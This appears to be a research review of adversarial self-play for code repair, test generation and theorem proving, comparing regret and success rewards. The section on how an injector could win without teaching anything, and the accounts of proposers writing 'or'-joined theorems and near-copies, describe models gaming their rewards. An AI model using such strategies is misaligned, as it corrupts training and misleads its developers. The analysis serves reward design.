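The term (1 − p)^8 is the probability that every attempt fails. The expected reward is −0.28 at p = 0.05, 0.34 at p = 0.2 and 0.09 at p = 0.5. It peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26, although the curve is nearly flat between 0.2 and 0.3. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. With more attempts, the injector could target a lower p, because a small solve rate would be easier to distinguish from zero.

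This reward sets a difficulty target without using a second agent. It depends on how often the solver succeeds, whether or not another model could do better. It is still closely related to estimated regret. With pass-or-fail scores, the reward for a valid bug is exactly

1.8 × (solver's best score − solver's average score) − 0.8.

The difference in brackets is eva's online score, and it has the same blind spot for cases that the target never gets right.

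### Why exact regret equals the success reward here

In Self-play SWE-RL, exact regret has no advantage over the success reward for any valid bug with reliable tests, because a repair always exists.

To see why, suppose the injector's patch b turns the original code into a buggy version. One of the checks has already shown that the chosen tests pass on the original code. A policy that submits the reverse of b restores that code, and the system restores the test files before grading, so this policy passes every test. The best possible score is therefore 1. If the solver repairs the bug with probability p, then

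exact regret = 1 − p = expected success reward.

The same argument works for a higher-order bug, which a policy can repair by undoing both the failed attempt and the original patch. The argument holds only if the tests give the same result every time. If a test passed during the check only by luck, the restored original code might fail it.

The construction of the task therefore guarantees that a repair exists, and a regret reward would add nothing to that guarantee. But the solver may be unable to work out the repair. Suppose the injector deletes a file containing a long table of random numbers, and the only relevant test compares the table's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with a stored value. The solver can read the test and run it any number of times, but it can't practically recover the numbers. Undoing the patch would still repair the bug, so exact regret is close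 to 1 and stays there however capable the solver becomes.

As with the unstated parameter name in SWE-bench Verified, regret is high because some possible policy happens to contain the hidden answer.

An injector rewarded for exact regret would have an incentive to delete such tables. The reward of −0.8 for a solve rate of zero removes that incentive, but it also penalises bugs that are too hard for the current solver but that a stronger one could fix.

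### What a reference agent would add

A reference agent could help separate these two kinds of bug if it has only the broken project and tests that the solver has. Each success would then show that some model could work out a repair from that information. If the agent also had the injector's patch, it would repair every bug, and the estimated regret would again equal the success reward.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a reference agent of this kind to a similar system. The solver was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the usual reference agent was a stronger frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the same input, tools and budget as the solver. In a preliminary study of 63 valid bugs, the solver failed all four attempts at 47. The reference agent repaired 17 of those 47 at least once in four attempts.

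All 47 bugs had a repair, because the tests had passed on the original code. The reward in Self-play SWE-RL would give all 47 the same −0.8. A PAIRED-style reward based on the reference agent's best attempt would give 1 for each of the 17 and 0 for each of the other 30. Some of those 30 may also have been possible to work out, but we can't tell which from the reference agent's failures.

In the full method, if the solver always fails and the reference agent succeeds at least half the time, the solver trains on the reference agent's repairs as worked examples. If the solver succeeds sometimes but less often than the reference agent, it trains on the bug by reinforcement learning. The injector earns a reward of 1 for a bug that meets either condition.

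Liang and colleagues tested whether the comparison helps choose bugs for reinforcement learning. All versions in the table used the same worked examples and started each round from the same model. The figures are success rates on SWE-Bench Pro, where the untrained solver scored 27.7%.

| Bugs chosen for reinforcement learning | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver sometimes succeeds, reference agent does better | 30.2% | 31.7% |
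| All bugs where the solver sometimes succeeds | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Random sample of those bugs, same number as in the first row | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| Solver sometimes succeeds, reference agent does worse | 28.1% | 29.8% |

This ranking is what a supporter of regret would expect, and it held on a second benchmark of command-line tasks. But the advantage over using every bug that the solver sometimes repairs was only 0.3 and 0.7 points on the two benchmarks, while the method's scores varied by about 1.1 points between evaluation runs. The training sets were also tiny, with nine bugs in the first round of reinforcement learning.

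The comparison is noisy. If two equally good agents each repair a bug half the time and each gets four attempts, the reference agent will have more successes about 36% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single attempt can change whether a bug qualifies.

Rewarding the injector for qualifying bugs made its bugs easier. The reference agent repaired 60.0% of them in all four attempts, up from 39.1% with an untrained injector, and the solver repaired 24.0% in all four, up from 8.7%. This is consistent with an incentive to avoid bugs that no agent can repair, although bugs that the solver always repairs have no training value either.

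As in the football experiments, the reference agent does not have to be stronger than the solver overall. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues used a smaller model as the reference agent. It solved 192 of the 731 benchmark tasks, compared with the solver's 199. After one round of training, the solver went from solving 195 of 688 comparable tasks to solving 208.

### The results and the reward ablation

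Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the solver had never seen such descriptions during self-play.

The main comparison was between self-play and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same software projects. The ordinary method used issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Flawed benchmark tasks affect the absolute scores, but both methods were tested on the same tasks.

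Two further comparisons suggest that both roles matter. Training only the injector made the model worse at repairing bugs. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than training both together, even though the researchers had removed duplicates and any bugs the solver could not repair.

The most important experiment for the question of regret is the reward ablation, in which Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the injector's reward. The injector earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that did not, so a trivial bug, a useful one and one that the solver could never solve all earned the same reward. The original reward had a "largely negligible" advantage over this simpler one.

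The original reward for a valid bug is a rescaled estimate of regret, with the solver as its own reference agent. The ablation therefore suggests that regret-based feedback contributed little to the results. Both versions kept the validity checks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them. It also compares benchmark scores, so it can't show whether the simpler reward led to more bugs that no solver could fix.

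Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. The injector makes a long series of decisions but receives a single number, which doesn't show which decisions made the bug hard. The reward formula supports this explanation. For a bug at the ideal solve rate of 0.26, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.44 across groups of eight attempts, but the expected reward is only 0.28 higher than for a bug that the solver repairs half the time. If two such bugs are compared once, the one further from the ideal rate will often get the higher reward.

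The paper also points out that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste computation but do little harm, and that human-written training tasks vary in difficulty too. Even without the solve rate in its reward, the injector changes as the solver improves, because the two are the same model.

The instructions for writing bugs mattered more. When simply asked for bugs, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least from these. Asking the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better. Mixing such removals with bugs made by reversing past changes to the project worked best.

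In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) also found only a small benefit from training the bug writer. They used single Python functions and a 7-billion-parameter model, and rewarded the bug writer for valid bugs with an intermediate solve rate. Training the bug writer and the solver together gave an average repair rate of 29.1%, 1.2 points more than training the solver on bugs from a frozen model. The comparison is not exact because the solver in the frozen version also trained on some reference bugs, which were written by people or taken from ordinary model errors.

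Their experiments also showed that, as training went on, the bugs remained valid and difficult but became less like real ones, a problem that neither regret nor a validity check addresses. The solver's performance on realistic bugs improved and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues then rewarded the bug writer for writing bugs that resembled the reference bugs, and mixed the reference bugs into the solver's training. Together, the two changes raised the average repair rate to 36.1%.

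### How an injector could win without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently clever injector could earn the highest expected reward while the solver learned nothing useful. The injector would need a task that the solver passes about 26% of the time, no matter what the solver does. They describe several ways to build such a task.

The injector's most direct way to keep the solve rate at its target is a test that draws a random number and fails 74% of the time. The solver's repairs don't change how often the test passes, so exact regret is zero, as with the coin flip. The proof that a repair always exists does not apply, because restoring the original code no longer guarantees a pass.

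The checks in Self-play SWE-RL leave some room for random tests. The injector cannot write a new test file, because every listed file must exist in the original project. But it writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads their output, and either could contain a random choice. A random test would have to pass on the original code and fail on the buggy code during the checks, which could happen by luck. Running each check several times would expose most such tests.

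Repeated runs would not expose a pseudo-random test. Such a test computes a hash of the code, a number that depends on every character, and passes or fails the code based on that number. The same code always gets the same result, but two equally good repairs can get different results because one contains an extra space. The injector can add an exception so that the original code always passes.

If the injector cannot alter any tests, it can put the random failure in the program itself and then obfuscate the whole project, rewriting the code so that it works as before but is almost impossible to read. The solver cannot find the random failure, and any other change risks making things worse, so its best strategy is to leave the code alone.

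The last strategy needs no randomness. The injector finds one kind of problem whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying long numbers, and makes the numbers longer whenever the solver improves. It can also chain easier tasks. If the solver completes each task 80% of the time, it completes six in a row about 26% of the time. Once the solver reaches 90% on each task, the injector needs a chain of 13 to keep the overall success rate about the same. The solver therefore keeps practising one narrow skill and learns little else.

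The table shows how these strategies would score under a regret reward when the solver's success rate is 26%. The last column subtracts the solver's average score from that of a frozen reference agent, which is assumed to be stronger than the solver and to have the same information.

| Task | Exact regret | Estimated regret from averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 0.74 | Up to 0.74 |
| Test that fails at random | 0 | About 0 |
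| Pseudo-random test keyed to the code | 0.74 | About 0, unless the reference agent can find code that passes |
| Random failure in obfuscated code | 0.74 | About 0 if the reference agent cannot read the code, up to 0.74 if it can |
| One narrow skill at adjustable difficulty | 0.74 | Up to 0.74 |

In Self-play SWE-RL, the injector gets the same expected reward, 0.37, for all five tasks. Exact regret rules out only the random test. It is high for the pseudo-random test and the obfuscated program because restoring the original code would pass the tests, even though the solver has no realistic way to restore it.

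A PAIRED-style reward would do better in this respect, because its reference agent has the same information as the solver. The injector would earn little for a pseudo-random test as long as the reference agent's repairs also passed only by chance. But if the reference agent could run the test, it might keep adding comments to the code until the hash came out right, and the injector would then be rewarded for teaching a worthless skill. The injector would be rewarded for obfuscating code only if the reference agent could understand the result, in which case the solver might learn to understand it too.

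These advantages depend on subtracting averages. If the estimate used the reference agent's best of eight attempts instead, the reward for this random test would be about 0.65, the peak calculated earlier. The reference agent also has to be stronger than the solver. If the two were equally good, their averages would match and the reward for ordinary bugs would also be zero.

No version of regret would stop the injector from concentrating on one narrow skill, such as long multiplication. A better reference agent would score higher on that skill, so the solver's regret is real. A separate reward for variety would address this more directly.

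Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities. They think that even a very capable injector might not find them if it has no awareness of how its training works. They still recommend three precautions:

- Base the tasks on a large and varied collection of real projects or documents.
- Keep the injector close to its original instructions, so that it learns to pass the checks and judge difficulty without discovering the narrow strategies.
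- Do not use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language unless it also continues to learn from human language.

The second precaution amounts to stopping well before equilibrium, which PAIRED's theorems depend on. Wei and colleagues expect useful learning to end once the injector is fully optimised, so they want enough self-play to produce varied tasks but not enough to reach that point. Their runs lasted 150 training steps, partly because the model became unstable and began to produce gibberish.

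### Test writers that need a reference solution

In related work, the adversary writes tests instead of bugs. It reads a programming problem and tries to write tests that another model's solutions will fail. A success reward would work badly on its own because it would also reward incorrect tests, such as one that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, which every correct program would fail.

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) prevents this by checking each test against a solution known to be correct. In its method, UTRL, a test consists of an input and an expected output, and it is valid only if the known solution produces that output. The test writer's main reward is the share of the other model's programs that fail at least one valid test. If three of its five tests are valid and together they catch four of six programs, this reward is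 4/6, or about 0.67. A second reward is based on the proportion of tests that are valid, with a minimum number of tests so that a single trivial test does not get the full reward.

For one test and one program, the main reward is 1 if the known solution passes and the program fails, and 0 otherwise. This equals the known solution's score minus the program's score, with negative results replaced by zero, so the known solution serves as the reference agent. Unlike PAIRED's reference agent, it never changes, is never too weak to pass a sound test, and cannot collude with the test writer. Because a test consists only of an input and an expected output, the test writer has no obvious way to add a random failure.

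A reference solution does not show whether the problem description is complete. Suppose the task is to return the longest word in a sentence, and the description does not mention ties. If the reference solution returns the first of two equally long words, a test containing a tie is valid by this rule, but a reasonable program that returns the second word would fail it. This is the same kind of defect as the unstated function name in the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified.

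The method produced useful tests. Lee and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each competition problem and kept the one that passed the most generated tests. With tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained by UTRL, 14.9% of the chosen programs were correct, compared with 13.3% with tests from the much larger GPT-4.1 and 20.3% with the benchmark's own tests. Training the two models in turn also produced a curriculum at first. After the program writer improved, the test writer's reward for catching faulty programs fell from 0.626 to 0.375, then recovered to 0.447 with more training. A third round brought no notable improvement.

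Later systems keep the reference solution but change how the model is trained. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, warn that a reward that ignores whether tests are correct encourages the model to exploit it. But they also found that a small model almost never received a reward if each test had to be correct and expose a faulty program from the start. They therefore reward correct tests first. Once about three-quarters of the tests are correct, they reward only those that also make a particular faulty program fail.

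*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk of collusion. If one model writes both the programs and the tests, and can see a program while testing it, it can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own work. *Code-A1* trains two separate models with opposing rewards, so the test writer can read each program and look for its particular weaknesses. When a test has a valid input but the wrong expected output, the system replaces that output with the one the known solution produces and keeps the test.

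The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that UTRL's adversarial training still depends on reference programs. *ACE* (2026) relaxes this requirement for its adversarial tests. Its adversary writes test inputs without expected outputs, and ACE judges programs by how they behave when they run. This avoids wrong expected outputs, but the tests can miss a program that runs normally and returns the wrong answer.

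## Removing the validity check: language models that set each other programming and proof tasks

Little changed when Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the bug injector's reward, but every version of their system kept its validity checks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the rewards and also removed the validity check. Without the check, training on Python programs failed under every reward they tried.

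### Seven training runs

In this system, one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays two roles. As the proposer, which is the adversary, it writes a short Python program and an input. As the solver, which is the target, it predicts what the program will output. Accepted programs go into a pool that supplies the solver's training tasks. Pu and colleagues varied three parts of the system:

- **The validity check.** When it is on, a program enters the pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. When it is off, the pool accepts any response that the system can parse.
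- **The solver's reward.** In one version, an answer earns 1 if it matches the program's true output. In the other, it earns the share of the solver's 16 answers that agree with it, whether or not they are right.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is always 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight new attempts. One version measures accuracy against the true output, and the other against the output that the proposer claimed.

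They repeated the experiment in a tiny language made for the purpose, with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The table gives the solver's accuracy on test problems after training.

| Validity check | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
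| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, whether the solver improved depended on the validity check, and the rewards made little difference. A solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself still improved from 0.14 to 0.67 with the check on, while even a solver rewarded for the true output ended near zero with it off. The pattern was the same on two related skills, working out a program's input and writing code.

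Switching off the check lets in both programs that crash and programs whose output varies, so the experiment doesn't show which kind does more damage.

### Two routes to collapse

A solver rewarded for agreement can become unanimous without being right. Suppose nine of its 16 answers are "3" and seven are "5". Each "3" gets a reward of 9/16 (0.56) and each "5" gets 7/16 (0.44), so the update makes "3" more likely even if the program prints 5. Once all 16 answers agree, each gets a reward of 1, and the solver stops learning because no answer is rewarded more than another. Without the validity check, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy rose to almost 1 within about 200 training steps.

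A solver rewarded for the true output fails for a different reason. Without the check, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the random order in which Python stores text in a set, or the way it displays decimals. As these programs filled the pool, the reward stopped reflecting whether the solver had reasoned correctly. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero, because purely random rewards should leave a model roughly where it started. The solver may have learned habits that suited the broken programs and applied them to sound ones.

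The tiny language blocks this second route because its expressions cannot have ambiguous results. Without the check, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that, for the first group, the language itself serves the same purpose as the check. With only 150 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the results show that the first group did not collapse, but they can't show whether the check would have helped it learn.

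Giving the proposer better information did not make up for the missing check. When the solver's reward relied on agreement, the Python runs collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver quickly settles on one answer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. In the tiny language, however, the proposer with true outputs led to a better final result, 0.38 against 0.18.

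### A check that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested a check that lets through a fixed share of the programs it should reject. They used the agreement reward for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer. Accuracy was 0.674 when the check let none of these programs through, 0.668 when it let through 5%, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%.

This collapse did not show in the average over a wider set of tests. At a leak rate of 40%, that average was 0.329, slightly above its value before training. The training data showed an earlier warning sign, as the gap between agreement and accuracy jumped from 0.16 to 0.44 at a leak rate of only 5%.

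The leak rate is not the share of broken programs in the pool. If a share b of the proposals is broken and the leak rate is ε, the broken share of the accepted programs is

bε / (bε + 1 − b).

At a leak rate of 40%, broken programs make up 29% of the pool if half the proposals are broken and 78% if nine-tenths are. A proposer that writes more broken programs as training continues can therefore raise their share of the pool even if the leak rate stays the same. Pu and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to a feedback loop of this kind.

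Another run kept the check strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict check. This is puzzling, because the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

Even with the strict check, progress stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Loosening the check didn't help, because the share of accepted proposals rose only at leak rates where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues instead recommend occasionally bringing in outside tasks.

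### Would regret have kept out the ambiguous programs?

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the validity check. However, they gave every proposer the success reward and did not test a regret reward based on a reference agent.

The table compares what such a reward would have been for four programs. One of them puts three words in a set and prints whichever comes first. Python can change the order from one run to the next, so we assume each word comes first a third of the time. We also assume that the solver and the reference agent both guess at random when they cannot know the answer, and that neither would guess a false output that the proposer made up.

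| Program | Success reward | Exact regret | Estimated regret from averages | Estimated regret from the reference agent's best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, so every answer counts as wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs properly, but the proposer claims a false output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints a random word, with a new run to grade each answer | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Prints a random word, with one recorded run to grade every answer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.63 |
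| Is sound, and the solver is right 40% of the time while the reference agent is always right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The success reward is higher for every broken program than for the sound one. Estimating regret by subtracting averages reverses this, so training a proposer on that estimate would favor sound programs. An estimate that uses the reference agent's best attempt, as PAIRED does, would still give a slightly higher reward for the random word than for the sound program.

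Even the estimate from averages could not replace the validity check, because it would only discourage the proposer from writing broken programs, and the solver would still train on the ones already in the pool. If few early proposals were valid, the proposer might get too little signal to improve, as may have happened in the mazes where no regret signal appeared. A regret reward for the proposer would also leave the agreement reward unchanged, so the solver could still learn to agree on wrong answers.

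The check would sometimes accept the program with three words, because two runs print the same word a third of the time. Even so, the check was strict enough to keep training stable.

### A regret reward that kept its checks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, tested a form of regret on a language model that writes whole interactive environments as Python programs. For each environment, the model also writes a hint. The same model then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and

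estimated regret = average score with the hint − average score without the hint.

The model with the hint therefore serves as the reference agent. If an environment is impossible, the hint doesn't help and the estimate is zero. But a large estimate does not prove that the model could have succeeded without the hint. Suppose the model must guess a secret four-digit number in one try, and the hint gives the first three digits. The hint raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, but practicing without the hint would teach the model nothing.

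Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to reveal the exact answer in its hint. In one of their examples, the hint gave away almost the whole pattern of actions the agent needed and raised its average score from 0 to 1. The agent could run its own tests in the environment, so a better agent might have discovered the pattern without the hint, but the estimated regret would be just as high if a better agent could not have done so.

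Hints can also mislead. For the study's two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the estimated regret was below zero for long periods. Liu and colleagues replaced negative values with zero.

Regret made up only 40% of the final reward. The other 60% favoured environments that the agent won between 40% and 60% of the time. Every environment also had to pass checks that its code was valid and would run. For environments in which the agent calls software tools, Liu and colleagues also checked that resets were deterministic and had a language model confirm that some tool could meet each success criterion.

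With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. It reached 55.9 with a different reward, which favoured environments where the agent's score was unusually high or low for the skill involved. This comparison supports the combined reward but doesn't show how much the regret part contributed, because no run used the difficulty part alone. Both versions kept the validity checks. Even late in training with the combined reward, the agent's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of the environments.

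### COvolve: a success reward with a path search

In *COvolve*, by Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 writes Python code for both the environments and the policies that act in them. The system stores every environment and policy it accepts. In each round, it generates several new environments and selects the one where the current mixture of policies succeeds least often. This is a success-based reward, so the system would always select an impossible environment if it generated one.

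Handwritten code prevents this in two of the three settings. In grid mazes with keys and locked doors, the program accepts a layout only if a path search finds a way to the goal, and it tries up to 1,000 layouts before giving up. In a two-dimensional navigation game, a similar search enlarges each obstacle by the agent's radius so that it doesn't route through gaps too narrow for the agent. The prompts tell GPT-5.2 not to change the maze path search, and environments that violate the constraints never reach the policies.

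The third setting, a driving simulator, relies more on instructions. The prompt requires that at least one workable driving strategy exist, bans trucks and buses, and forbids removing existing safeguards. No search confirms that a route through the traffic exists, and such a search would be hard to write because other cars and pedestrians move unpredictably.

A single impossible environment would waste a round and also affect COvolve's mixture of policies, because COvolve chooses that mixture by applying Wald's maximin rule to the success rates in all saved environments. The table gives invented success rates for two policies.

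| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Impossible environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

With only the first two environments, the best mixture uses Policy A a third of the time, which gives a success rate of 0.6 in both. With the impossible environment included, every mixture has a lowest success rate of zero, so the rule no longer favours any of them. Minimax regret would ignore the impossible environment. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest adding minimax regret in future work to control difficulty without handwritten rules for each setting.

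### Discarding tasks that nobody solved

Some systems avoid tasks with a solve rate of zero. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discards such problems even though conventional optimisation software has already solved them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trains a task generator to favour mathematics and coding problems that the target solves one to three times in eight. Both approaches lose problems that are valid but too hard for the current target, such as the 17 bugs in *SWE-growth* that the solver never repaired but a stronger model did.

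### Theorems that are provable but worthless

A solve rate above zero is most convincing in formal mathematics, because one proof accepted by Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, shows that a theorem is provable. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can still learn to write theorems that are provable and hard but teach the solver little.

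The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. In each round, a proposer wrote an easier, related theorem for every unproved target. The solver then made eight attempts at each new theorem and each target. The proposer received no reward for a new theorem if every attempt failed, so every rewarded theorem had a verified proof. It also received no reward for the easiest 30% of new theorems in the batch. For the rest, the reward was 1 minus the solve rate.

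With this reward alone, the theorems got worse over a long run. After about 4 million outputs, the proposer began to write long conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". Eventually almost all its theorems had this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the targets'.

Such theorems can be hard without being useful. An invented example is "For every whole number n, either n is prime, or n² + n is even, or n is greater than 50." The theorem is provable because n² + n is always even. The solver has to work out which part to prove, but it learns nothing about prime numbers.

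A regret reward would not have prevented this, because exact regret equals the success reward on provable theorems, as it does on valid bugs in Self-play SWE-RL. Estimated regret would also be high, because a stronger prover used as the reference agent would find the proof more often.

Bailey and colleagues instead added a third model, the Guide, to judge whether each new theorem is useful. The Guide rates its relevance to the target theorem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy rating of 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it does not. The Guide's score is zero if complexity is 3 or 4. Otherwise it is

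relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with any negative result replaced by zero. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A highly relevant theorem scores zero if its conclusion strings together many unrelated alternatives. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the reward based on the solve rate, so a theorem has to do well on both.

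With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long as the targets and rarely used "or". This was partly by design, because Bailey and colleagues had looked for flaws in a long trial run and told the Guide to mark them down. The number of targets proved is a better test. The solver proved more targets with the Guide throughout training, and a fitted curve predicts that it would eventually prove 67.1% of them, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. The difference is small, since the fitted limit varied by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped random data points. Without the Guide, the solver proved fewer targets even though it had far more provable theorems to practise on.

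A proposer that received neither the target theorems nor the Guide's scores produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The solver did better with a proposer that received the targets but was never trained, and better still with the trained proposer without the Guide. Training the proposer on solve rates was therefore useful despite the decline in quality, as long as each new theorem started from a target.

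The Guide did not change during training. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns which theorems help, for example from cases where practice on a new theorem soon led to a proof of its target.

*CompassPlay* tries to measure usefulness directly, on the same 3,323 targets. Its proposer starts from a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. The program then calculates how training on each theorem's proof would change the solver's parameters. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

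The proposer soon began copying the original theorem, which easily earned a high reward. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the share of near-copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. After 150 iterations, this version had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the version rewarded only on solve rate. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time, but each version was run only once.
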